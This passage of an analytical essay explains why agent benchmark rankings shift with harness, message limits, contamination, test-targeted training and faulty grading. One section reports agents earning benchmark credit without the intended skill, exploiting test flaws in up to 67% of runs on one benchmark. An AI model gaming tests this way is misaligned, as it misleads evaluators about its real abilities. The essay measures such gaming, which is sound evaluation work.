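Sonnet leads by 9.8 points in ReAct and trails by 3.8 in Claude Code. The change of 13.6 points measures how much the switch to Claude Code favours Qwen over Sonnet. Among all 14 models with this interface, Qwen3.7-Max ties for last place in ReAct and for third in Claude Code, while Sonnet falls from fourth to twelfth. Each figure comes from a single run, but the change is about three times as large as its standard error from run-to-run variation. (It is also one of the larger reversals among many possible pairs, so a typical pair would change less.)

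All three Anthropic models did better in ReAct than in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, by 1.6 to 4.3 points, although a vendor's harness might be expected to favour its models. All four Qwen models did better in Claude Code, by 2.6 to 9.3 points.

The most extreme scores probably come from technical problems. In OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 22.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 32.9%, although both scored at least 60% in every other harness. Sonnet averaged 4.8 steps per task there and GPT-5.5 averaged 8.3, while the other 12 models averaged between 10.3 and 15.0. The two models' sessions may have ended before the work was done. A reader who saw only the OpenClaw ranking could easily conclude that two leading models are bad at office work.

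### How much of the spread affects the ranking

Liu and colleagues ran ten of the models in all five of their harnesses with both interfaces. For a given model and interface, scores in the best and worst harnesses typically differed by 8.6 points, and the difference ranged from 3.5 to 15.4 points. Kimi K3 averaged 76.0% in DeepAgents and 69.4% in OpenClaw across the two interfaces.

These ranges overstate how much harnesses change the ranking, partly because they include noise. If a model had a 68% chance of passing each task, five runs in the same harness would span about 5 points on average. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes this figure somewhat smaller. The ranges also include differences between harnesses that affect all models alike and so do not change their order. With the full list of functions, the ten models averaged 70.1% in ReAct and 61.9% in OpenClaw.

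The variation in the 50 scores for each interface comes from differences between models, differences between harnesses, and a remainder that reflects how well particular models suit particular harnesses, plus noise. With the full list of functions, these shares are 39%, 39% and 22%. With search, they are 54%, 21% and 26%. Only the remainder can change the ranking, and noise between runs could account for as much as two thirds to three quarters of it. For these ten models, the harness therefore affected the scores much more than it affected the order. The calculation leaves out the Claude and GPT models, which did not run in every combination, and two of those had the largest changes of all.

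### Why three other harnesses barely differed

Naik and colleagues ran their six models in three harnesses, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara, and concluded that the choice of harness has minimal impact. They report that each model's score varied by at most two to three points, though their results table shows a slightly larger range of 3.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Model | LlamaIndex | LangChain | Vectara |
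|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3 | 73.8 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.8 | 69.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.8 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |

The models rank almost the same under every harness. Two adjacent models swap places between LlamaIndex and each of the other harnesses, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. Differences between models account for 92% of the variation in the table and differences between harnesses for 2%, while chance could explain the rest. Naik and colleagues also observe that the order closely matches established general rankings, but they do not name an index or calculate a correlation.

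The averages hide some larger differences. On the email scenarios, GPT-5.2 Pro ranked first in LlamaIndex with a score of 86.0 but tied for third in LangChain with 69.0. Such differences mostly cancelled out across all six kinds of work.

The models' averages span about ten points in both studies, so a wider range of models does not explain the contrast with OfficePrism. The number of harnesses explains a little of it. If scores vary equally, the range across five harnesses is about 1.4 times the range across three, but the typical range in OfficePrism is nearly four times that in the other study.

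Task length is probably not the full explanation. A typical scenario in *Guardian Agent Bench* takes about two rounds of tool calls, so a harness has little chance to manage a long history well or badly. But OfficePrism also has short tasks, and scores differ between harnesses on those too. On its easiest level, where half of the reference solutions need only one call, the median score with the full list of functions ranged from 75.7% in OpenClaw to 85.8% in ReAct and Claude Code, a wider range than on its hardest level.

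I find two other explanations more likely. An OfficePrism agent has more than a hundred functions, while one in *Guardian Agent Bench* has fewer than three on average, so how a harness presents them matters much more in OfficePrism. Naik and colleagues also connected all three harnesses through the same adapter, with the same instructions and tools. This allows a clean comparison of the underlying software, but it removes many of the differences users would find between complete products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw. When Naik and colleagues added their own checks to LlamaIndex, the scores changed more than they usually did when switching from LlamaIndex to another harness, which supports this explanation.

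Neither study shows which explanation is right. Running the OfficePrism tasks through a shared adapter would test the second one directly. (Seven of the eight people who wrote *Guardian Agent Bench* work at Vectara, the company that makes one of the three harnesses, but the result does not favour its product: the three harnesses' averages are within about a point of each other.)

### The reliability of a ranking of models

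These comparisons leave open how many harnesses and tasks a benchmark needs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* addresses this with a method from educational testing called generalisability theory. It starts from the earlier definition of reliability, the share of variation that comes from real differences, and splits the noise by source. For a benchmark that runs every model on the same tasks in the same harnesses, the reliability of the model ranking is

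$$R_{\text{model}}=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_H}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T\,n_H}}$$

Here $n_T$ is the number of tasks and $n_H$ is the number of harnesses. The variances are as follows.

- *σ²* with subscript *M* is the variance between models that remains when one averages over all tasks and harnesses of the kind tested. This is what a ranking of models should measure.
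- *σ²* with subscript *MT* is the model-task variance. It is large when each model is unusually good at some tasks and bad at others, and more tasks average it out.
- *σ²* with subscript *MH* is the model-harness variance, which is large when different harnesses suit different models. Only more harnesses reduce it.
- *σ²* with subscript *e* is the residual, which combines luck in a single run with anything specific to one model on one task in one harness. More tasks and more harnesses both reduce it.

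The formula has no term for overall task difficulty or harness quality because these raise or lower all the models' scores together.

Suppose that the variance between models is 1, the model-task variance 1, the model-harness variance 0.5 and the residual 3.29. The last figure is π²/3, which the method uses because it analyses successes and failures in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With 50 tasks and two harnesses,

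$$R_{\text{model}}=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{50}+\frac{0.5}{2}+\frac{3.29}{100}}\approx 0.77$$

The harness term, 0.25, makes up most of the noise. The table shows what happens with other numbers of tasks and harnesses.

| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.86 |

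Doubling the tasks and doubling the harnesses both require 200 runs per model, but the extra tasks raise reliability by about 0.02 and the extra harnesses by 0.09. Even unlimited tasks would raise reliability less than two more harnesses would. If the model-harness variance were smaller, adding tasks would help more relative to adding harnesses.

Likewise, on OfficePrism with the full list of functions, a ranking of the ten models from a single harness has a reliability of about 0.55, compared with about 0.86 for a ranking by their average over all five harnesses. These figures account for variation between harnesses and runs, but not for the choice of the 420 tasks.

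### Ranking systems instead of models

A company that has already decided to use a particular model in a particular harness needs a ranking of systems. If a model does well because it suits its harness, that is a real advantage for the company, so the variance it causes moves from the noise to the signal:

$$R_{\text{system}}=\frac{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_H^2+\sigma_{MH}^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_H^2+\sigma_{MH}^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2+\sigma_{HT}^2+\sigma_e^2}{n_T}}$$

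The new terms are the variance between harnesses (*H*) and the harness-task variance (*HT*), which is large when each harness suits particular tasks. In the example, if both are zero, 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.95 for systems. All the noise now shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so adding tasks can make this ranking as reliable as needed.

A third formula gives the expected agreement between the model rankings from two harnesses on the same tasks:

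$$R_{\text{between harnesses}}=\frac{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MT}^2/n_T}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MT}^2/n_T+\sigma_{MH}^2+\sigma_e^2/n_T}$$

In the example it is 0.64. Model-task variance counts as signal here because both harnesses are run on the same tasks, so a model that happens to suit those tasks has the same advantage in both.

### Results from nine agentic benchmarks

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* applies these formulas to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton University. The data contain 29,923 runs by 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model) in 13 harnesses. Each of the nine benchmarks has two or three harnesses, usually a general one and at least one built for that benchmark.

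| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Harnesses | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 45 | 3 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | 3 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Scientific data analysis | 102 | 2 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | 3 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
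| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Software repairs | 50 | 2 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 307 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 165 | 2 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | Web research | 33 | 2 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Tasks on live websites | 300 | 2 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

The reliabilities in the last three columns range from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. All nine benchmarks can therefore rank the tested systems well, but several provide very little evidence about which model would do better in another harness. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by about 0.10 on τ-bench Airline and by less on the other benchmarks. The number of tasks explains little of the difference in model reliability between benchmarks. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks and the least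 reliable model ranking, while CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks and the most reliable one.

Agreement between harnesses ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The harness also affects which tasks an agent solves, probably more than the model does. Across the nine benchmarks, there is an 84% probability that the harness-task variance is larger than the model-task variance. Agents with different harnesses can thus have similar overall scores while solving different tasks.

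These estimates are uncertain because two or three harnesses are too few to represent harnesses in general. The 95% interval for the lowest agreement, 0.151, runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The figures for USACO are especially weak because almost none of its 13 models ran in both harnesses, giving only 14 combinations of model and harness. Comparing a general harness with a specialised one probably produces more disagreement than comparing two general ones.

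Reliability also depends on how different the models are, so a low figure in the table means only that the benchmark cannot separate these models from these harnesses, not that the benchmark is bad. If the goal is to rank models across different kinds of work, pooling several benchmarks can make the ranking more reliable at the same cost.

### When a limit on messages decides the score

Benchmarks also limit how many steps an agent may take, and a strict limit can penalise models that take more steps. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a cybersecurity benchmark. In each of its 50 tasks, the agent reads reports about cyberattacks, searches security logs for traces of an attack and writes a rule to detect it. An agent that reaches the published limit of 70 messages gets zero for the whole task, including the stages it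 has already completed.

Garg and colleagues tested 19 open-weight and seven proprietary models at this limit and at 300 messages. To save money, they did not repeat attempts that had finished under a lower limit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks at the published limit and on none at 250. Its average score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the lower score partly reflected how many messages it needed.

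The higher limit also changed which model came first. At 70 messages, Kimi K3 had the highest score, 0.69, and led the best proprietary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 0.010. The 95% interval for this lead is −0.042 to 0.055, so the result does not show which model is better. At 300 messages, the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash came first with 0.74, followed by Kimi K3 with 0.72 and two proprietary models, Grok 4.6 with 0.71 and Claude Opus 5 with 0.69.

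These results do not show that open-weight models are better once they have enough messages. GLM's 0.74 comes from a run with a limit of 150 messages, in which Garg and colleagues repeated the two unfinished tasks at 300. In a separate run of all 50 tasks at 300 messages, GLM scored 0.70, which would put it third, behind Kimi and Grok, and the intervals for both gaps include zero. The limit changed which model came first, but neither setting clearly separates the best open-weight model from the best proprietary one. Garg and colleagues therefore claim that the best models of each kind are about equal, without ranking them.

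The models differ more clearly in cost. The 50 tasks cost about $2 with GLM-5.3-Flash, $28 with Grok 4.6 and $50 with Claude Opus 5. A message limit doesn't account for differences in cost per message. A buyer who cares about cost could instead set a spending limit, which would give GLM-5.3-Flash many more messages than the other two.

Some limits reflect what the task requires. If an analyst needs a detection rule within ten minutes, the benchmark should count a model that takes an hour as having failed. But to test what a model can do, evaluators should report how many attempts reached the limit and rerun those with a higher one. If the rank gap disappears, the model could do the work but was too slow for the original limit.

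### Time and computing power

Extra time helps some agents more than others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* reports an experiment on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. The agent had to find and operate a specialised scientific model within 5, 10 or 20 minutes. The experiment also varied the size of the agent's own model, the information it received, whether it kept its reasoning, and how strongly the instructions asked it to check its answer, giving 432 setups for each task.

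The amount of information the agent received had the largest effect, ahead of the time limit and the size of the model. It ranged from the task alone to the task plus a complete recipe for using the right scientific model. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. A short time limit can therefore hide an advantage that stronger models would show with more time.

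About 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same setup. Evaluators who run each setup only once could easily credit a harness or a longer time limit with a difference that came from chance.

The test machine can also affect a score. Agents often install software and run programs, and a program that needs more memory than the machine has will crash. One agent might then fail while another passes with an equally correct approach that uses less memory. More memory would help only the first agent, just as a new harness can help one model more than another. Slow machines have a similar effect when the time limit is short, because the agent spends more of its time waiting.

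Computing resources can also affect which version of an open-weight model is tested. The experiment on scientific tasks used compressed versions of all three Qwen models, with each number in the model stored in eight bits, because resources were limited. A compressed version may score differently from the one the vendor serves, so two benchmarks that list the same open-weight model may have tested slightly different versions.

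### Finding the cause of a particular rank gap

These comparisons suggest an order of work for investigating a rank gap. Reading the logs takes the least effort and shows how many attempts ended in a timeout, a crash or a rejected tool call. Rerunning only those attempts with more time or memory shows how much those failures matter. Rerunning all the models in a second harness takes more work, but it is the only direct test of whether the first harness favoured some of them. That test also needs a repeat run in the original harness, because the ranking may change just as much between two identical runs.

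The coding-assistant test by Podivilov and colleagues shows why the logs are worth reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed the automated checks in 23 sessions, three fewer than Claude Opus 4.7, but four of its sessions timed out. If all four were counted as failures and would have passed with more time, Gemini would have 27 passes, one more than Opus. That assumption is the most favourable to Gemini, which may have timed out because it was stuck. Rerunning the four sessions with a longer limit would show whether it was stuck or needed more time.

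## Checking for training aimed at the test and for flawed tasks

If a model's rank gap remains in a second harness and with higher limits, the cause may be the way vendors trained their models or a fault in the benchmark. Training can raise a score on one benchmark without making the model better at other work. A faulty task can reject correct work or give undeserved credit.

### Three reasons a score can be too high

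A model may do well on an airline customer service benchmark because its training data contain the benchmark's tasks and answers, which is called contamination. It may also do well because its vendor trained it on thousands of other airline conversations. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and do not consider it malpractice. Or the benchmark may give full marks to runs that required no customer service skill, in which case it lacks protocol validity.

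| Cause | Where scores rise | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | On the tasks the model saw in training | The model can reproduce task texts or solutions, and does worse on new tasks of the same kind |
| Training on the test task | On all tasks of that kind, including new ones | The model's lead shrinks when every model gets the same preparation |
| Low protocol validity | On tasks that can be passed without the intended skill | Logs show credit for the wrong kind of work, and scores fall after evaluators repair the test |

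Like harnesses, these causes change the ranking only if they help some models more than others, but a small difference is enough when models are close. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a model that remembers the answers to ten tasks it would otherwise fail gains two points. Neighbouring agents in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified are at most 1.4 points apart (Dong et al., 2026, *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*).

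Keeping the tasks private prevents contamination but not training on the test task, because a vendor can train a model on similar tasks without seeing the real ones. Open-weight models trailed by about as much on the private teamwork tasks as on the public ones, but differences in such training could still explain part of that gap.

### Contamination on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of contamination on an agentic benchmark. The benchmark's 500 problems come from public software projects, whose code and release notes many vendors use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about each problem over 15 turns, varying its prompts to find out what they remembered. GPT-5 had been given the official fix, so another model checked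 that it had not revealed too much. Each of the three models questioned reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of some problems.

These examples show that all three models, each from a different vendor, had been trained on some of the benchmark. They don't show how many problems each model had been trained on or whether contamination changed the ranking.

OpenAI also found that many of the problems were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and judged 82 of them (59.4%) to have serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem did not mention. To pass one problem, a model had to create a function with a particular name that the description never gave.

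Flaws like this increase the advantage from contamination, because a model trained on the official fix can reproduce the name. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. At that level, a model's rank depends increasingly on problems that are very hard to pass without inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

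OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning revealed some contamination there too, but it was rarer, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Training on the test task is harder to detect, because the model has not memorised anything in particular. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed adjusting for it by training all models on the same relevant data before testing them. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) then tested whether this makes benchmarks agree, in a large-scale experiment with five steps.

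1. They searched a standard collection of tests for benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. They found 37 and kept 24, mostly multiple-choice tests of language, common sense, science, medicine and mathematics.
2. They chose 61 open-weight models from six families, ranging from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. None had more than 14 billion parameters.
3. They tested every model on every benchmark as released, which they call direct evaluation.
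4. They fine-tuned (briefly trained further) a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, using the same training examples for all models. They tried three training settings and kept the copy that did best on a separate set of questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.
5. They tested these copies, ranked the models again and calculated Kendall's coefficient for each of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

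The average coefficient rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Two benchmarks rank 76% of model pairs in the same order at a coefficient of 0.52 and 88% at 0.76, so equal preparation removed about half of the disagreement.

The change was largest for benchmarks that had seemed unusual. Average agreement between NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74 after fine-tuning. Even the two mathematics tests agreed at only 0.55 before fine-tuning, and this rose to 0.84. A single statistical dimension accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after the models were fine-tuned equally.

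Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had created this agreement by making the models more alike. They ranked the original models by how well they predicted new text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For base models, which have had only the first stage of training, this ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at 0.78, so the common order was already present before fine-tuning. For models that had also learned to follow instructions, the figure was only 0.51, which makes the check less convincing for the kind of model people normally use.

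Better measurement may also explain some of the rise. A small model that cannot handle a multiple-choice format scores close to chance, so its rank among such models is mostly luck. Fine-tuning would lift these models above chance and make their ranks more reliable, even if no vendor had prepared for any particular test. The choice of benchmarks may also have helped a little, because Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks after problems with fine-tuning, such as too few models improving.

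The experiment is still good evidence that much of the disagreement between question-and-answer benchmarks reflects differences in task preparation. It is only indirect evidence about agentic benchmarks, because none of the models used tools and none was a leading proprietary model. Fine-tuning for an agentic benchmark would require practice tasks with working environments, and many vendors of proprietary models do not let outsiders fine-tune them easily. The models also varied greatly in size, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. This cannot explain the rise in agreement, since the models were the same before and after fine-tuning, but it means that agreement among a few similar models would probably be below 0.76.

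### A version without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of a substitute can affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small model on different sets of 1,000 mathematics examples, and its accuracy on one test varied by more than 16 points. They developed a method that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

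The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, mainly to learn the format. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It answers each question 32 times, and the reward treats the most common answer as correct. The evaluators then test the model as usual.

The model practises on the test questions but never sees their answers (apart from the one example), so this is not contamination in the usual sense. Wang and Heckel also trained several models on half of a 500-question test and found almost the same accuracy on the other half, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions.

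This method raised the rank correlation between two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91. The correlation stayed high between two benchmarks whose rankings already agreed. In a test with one small model, the method took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while fine-tuning on a training set took 32 times as long.

The results also cast doubt on some published gains from extra training. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning scored 27 points higher than the original on average, but the difference almost disappeared after all the models, including the original, received the same preparation. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a stronger model and kept its lead.

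Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains reflect familiarity with the task, not better reasoning. The size of the effect is less certain, because the scores before preparation came from different papers, which may have used different settings. The conclusion also depends on what counts as better reasoning. The original model caught up by practising mathematics problems, as its rivals had done earlier. It may already have had the ability and only needed to learn the format, or both kinds of training may have taught the same skill. Since a single known answer was enough to start the process, the model probably did not learn much new mathematics.

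The method does not yet extend to agentic benchmarks. Wang and Heckel tested it on medical diagnosis when the prompt contained all the information, but not on the version in which the model must request examinations and laboratory results. They also say that majority voting is unsuitable for writing code, because agreement between several programs does not reliably show that they are correct.

### Preparation as part of what a buyer gets

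A company that chooses a model will normally use it as released. If one model handles insurance claims better because its vendor trained it on insurance claims, it is the better model for an insurer. Giving its rivals the same training before the test would hide a real advantage. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct evaluation is the right way to measure how a model performs now, and recommend equal preparation for measuring what it could achieve after further training.

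They also argue that a buyer should not simply pick the benchmark closest to its own work, because benchmarks meant to measure the same skill often disagree, no benchmark matches a company's work exactly, and many companies adapt a model before using it. The last reason does not apply to a buyer that will not fine-tune the model. For that buyer, the best evidence is a direct test on its own tasks.

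The other two reasons matter when a buyer relies on someone else's benchmark. Training on insurance claims is useful to an insurer, but a shipping company that reads the same leaderboard needs to know whether it also helps with shipping claims. Preparation misleads buyers only to the extent that it raises benchmark scores without helping with their work, and researchers can measure how much it does so.

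### Does training for one coding benchmark help with other coding tasks?

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) measured this for SWE-bench Verified in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They took seven open-weight models that other developers had trained for SWE-bench-style software repair and compared each with the model it was based on.

Three of the four tests use Django, the software project that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. In these tests, a model writes a missing piece of code from its description, completes a half-written piece, or finds and repairs a broken one. The fourth test, LiveCodeBench, consists of self-contained programming puzzles. If the training had made the models better at programming, it should have helped most on the Django tests.

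| Test | Models that improved | Models that got worse | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 0 | +13.4 to +33.2 |
| Django, writing code | 6 | 1 | −47.1 to +4.7 |
| Django, completing code | 1 | 6 | −48.8 to +0.8 |
| Django, repairing code | 1 | 6 | −33.4 to +4.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 5 | −8.5 to +2.1 |

Outside SWE-bench, scores fell in 18 cases and rose in 10. The largest declines came from two models that sometimes failed to follow the instructions. Without those two models, scores fell in 11 cases and rose in 9, so the results are better evidence that the training did not transfer than that it did harm. The training may have transferred slightly to writing code, where six of the seven models improved, but none by more than 5 points.

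The effect on the ranking is clearest among the five models that share a 32-billion-parameter base. The base model ranks last of the five on SWE-bench Verified, at 7.0%, but first on both completing and repairing Django code. Someone choosing a code-completion model by SWE-bench score would have picked one that was 5 points worse at completion than the base model.

Shibaev and colleagues also trained two models on each of the three Django tasks. All six resulting models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5.3 to 23.1 points. On the other tests, their scores fell in 13 cases and rose in 5.

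These were small open-weight models with narrow training, and the Django tests ran once without a harness. The SWE-bench scores came from the developers' own reports and involved a harness, so access to tools may explain part of the difference. Leading vendors train on far more varied material. Shibaev and colleagues consider a vendor's improvement more convincing when it appears across many benchmarks, including some outside coding. Their results therefore show that a large gain on one agentic benchmark can be almost entirely specific to that benchmark, but they don't show that this is true of the leading models' gains.

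### Why leaderboards reward targeted training

Vendors may train for a benchmark even if they would prefer not to. In Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, a mathematical model shows why. Each developer *i* has a model of true quality *θ* and chooses how much effort *e* to spend on preparing it for the benchmark. The score *v* rises with both. The developer's payoff is the reward *R* for its rank minus the cost *c* of the effort:

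$$U_i=R_{\text{rank}(v_i)}-c(e_i),\qquad v_i=v(\theta_i,\;e_i+\Delta)$$

Here *Δ* is preparation that the benchmark's designer gives to every model before the test. It is zero on an ordinary leaderboard.

Suppose, for example, that it is zero, model A would score 70 without preparation, model B would score 69, each extra point costs 1, and first place is worth 10. If neither developer prepares, B's developer can take first place for little more than 1. A's developer then has a reason to prepare too, and the two may keep outspending each other until overtaking is no longer worth the cost. At that point B's developer does best to spend nothing, since it will lose anyway. But then A's developer is wasting its money, because A would win without preparation. If A's developer stops spending, B's developer can again overtake for little more than 1.

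Whatever effort each developer chooses, at least one would do better by changing its own, so there is no Nash equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that this is generally true of ordinary leaderboards, and that if an equilibrium does exist, it ranks the models by true quality. The danger is therefore that the contest never settles, and the ranking at any moment may depend on who prepared most recently.

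Equal preparation uses up the easy gains, so each further point costs more. If each further point cost 20 in the example, overtaking A would cost more than first place is worth, so neither developer would train for the benchmark and A would stay ahead. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough equal preparation produces exactly one equilibrium, in which no developer trains for the benchmark and the ranking follows true quality.

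In an experiment with five Qwen2.5 models, after every model had received 3,000 training steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. However, each model was at least twice as large as the next smaller one, so changing the ranking of rival flagship models, whose abilities are more similar, might take far fewer steps.

The theory explains why vendors have an incentive to train for benchmarks, but it does not measure how much any vendor does so. In the theory, a higher rank is also the only benefit of preparation. In practice, a vendor may train a model on accounting because accountants will pay for a model that does it well, and that training is useful regardless of its effect on the model's rank.

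### How often scores did not reflect the intended skill

Even a model with no special preparation can get a misleading score if the test does not require the skill it is supposed to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agentic benchmarks. A language model judged whether each run had earned credit without the intended skill, and had to cite evidence from the records.

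The share of such runs ranged from 0% to 67.0%. There were 431 in total, or 18% of the runs examined, but 331 came from a single benchmark, Frontier Science. Among the other runs, the share was about 5%. These shares are not estimates for agentic benchmarks in general, because Shao and colleagues selected some of the runs for looking suspicious, and the Frontier Science figure covers only runs that had passed. On 53 runs that people had labelled, the judge correctly flagged 29 of the 38 misleading ones and wrongly flagged two others.

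Frontier Science is the only benchmark for which they compare two models. Among passing runs, 65.0% of GPT-5.5's and 69.7% of Kimi K2.6's were misleading, a difference that chance could explain. Their counts also allow a rough check of the ranking. Counting every misleading pass as a failure lowers GPT-5.5's score from 59% (283 of 480 runs) to 21% and Kimi's from 44% (211 of 480) to 13%, but the order stays the same.

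A benchmark can greatly overstate what models can do and still rank them correctly if its flaw helps them all to a similar extent. Results from two models on one benchmark are not enough to tell how often this happens. A model that usually does the work as intended would rank too low relative to one that does not, but the two models compared here did not differ in this way.

### Flawed tasks and faulty grading

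Faults can also make scores too low. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, broken environments and wrong grading, and reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 20.6% for agentic and tool-use benchmarks and 14.1% for coding benchmarks, both below the overall rate.

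The true shares may be lower, because some of the agent's reports were wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2, it found 14 of the 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had identified independently. Of its 24 findings, 58% clearly matched the maintainers' list, though some of the rest were real faults missing from the list.

A flawed task can affect some models more than others, for example when its test accepts only one of several reasonable solutions. Wang and colleagues report that removing flawed tasks changed the rankings on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 and raised average scores by almost 10%.

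Rank changes like these often reflect small differences in score. *UTBoost* (2025) added missing tests to SWE-bench and corrected the way it read test results, which changed 24% of the ranks on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on a smaller version. The top two agents on Verified had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, and both scored 53.6% after the correction. The original lead was four problems out of 500, too few to show which agent was better. Dong et al. found that a scoring correction reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but also that no two neighbours in the top ten of the three leaderboards they examined were statistically distinguishable before the correction.

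Grading faults can have much larger effects. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, rechecked the airline customer-service results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Across 41 of the 50 tasks, a general harness scored 13 points lower than one made for the benchmark. But grading started only if a conversation ended in a particular way, which the general harness's conversations often didn't. Only 51% of its runs were graded, compared with 98% for the other harness, and the leaderboard counted ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs by the benchmark's own rule, the general harness rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed.

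This fault affected the rankings of models as well as harnesses. Among 27 sets of runs, each with one model in one harness, correcting the fault reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs (14%). *Agent Evaluation Reliability* used data from the same leaderboard, so the low reliability it found for ranking models on this benchmark may partly reflect ungraded runs rather than real differences in how well models suit harnesses.

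A fault in the evaluator's own software can change which agent ranks first. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) ran 4,320 customer-service conversations and initially measured a success rate of 94.3%. The benchmark's grading function had left the correct solution in the database, and Chen's software then read the database again and counted that solution as the agent's work. After correction, the rate was 65.5%. Each agent's score fell by 24 to 34 percentage points, which changed the agent in first place.

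All of these scores looked plausible, so nobody could have found the faults from the leaderboard alone. Chen recommends checking that the grader passes the official solution and fails an agent that does nothing. The airline benchmark would fail the second check on some tasks, because they count as solved if the database is unchanged at the end. These tasks account for most of the general harness's improvement after regrading. On the tasks that required a change, its score rose only from 28% to 33%.

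## Testing whether models have different strengths

If a rank gap is larger than chance would produce, appears again in a second harness and does not come from faulty tasks, the model may really be better or worse at that kind of work than its general score suggests. A strength that the vendor produced through training is still real if it carries over to new tasks of the same kind.

The most direct test is to repeat the comparison on new tasks of the same kind. Suppose a model's general score predicts 60 points on a set of office tasks and the model gets 68. On a second set of office tasks, the extra 8 points should mostly disappear if they were luck, but the model should beat its prediction again if it has a real strength in office work.

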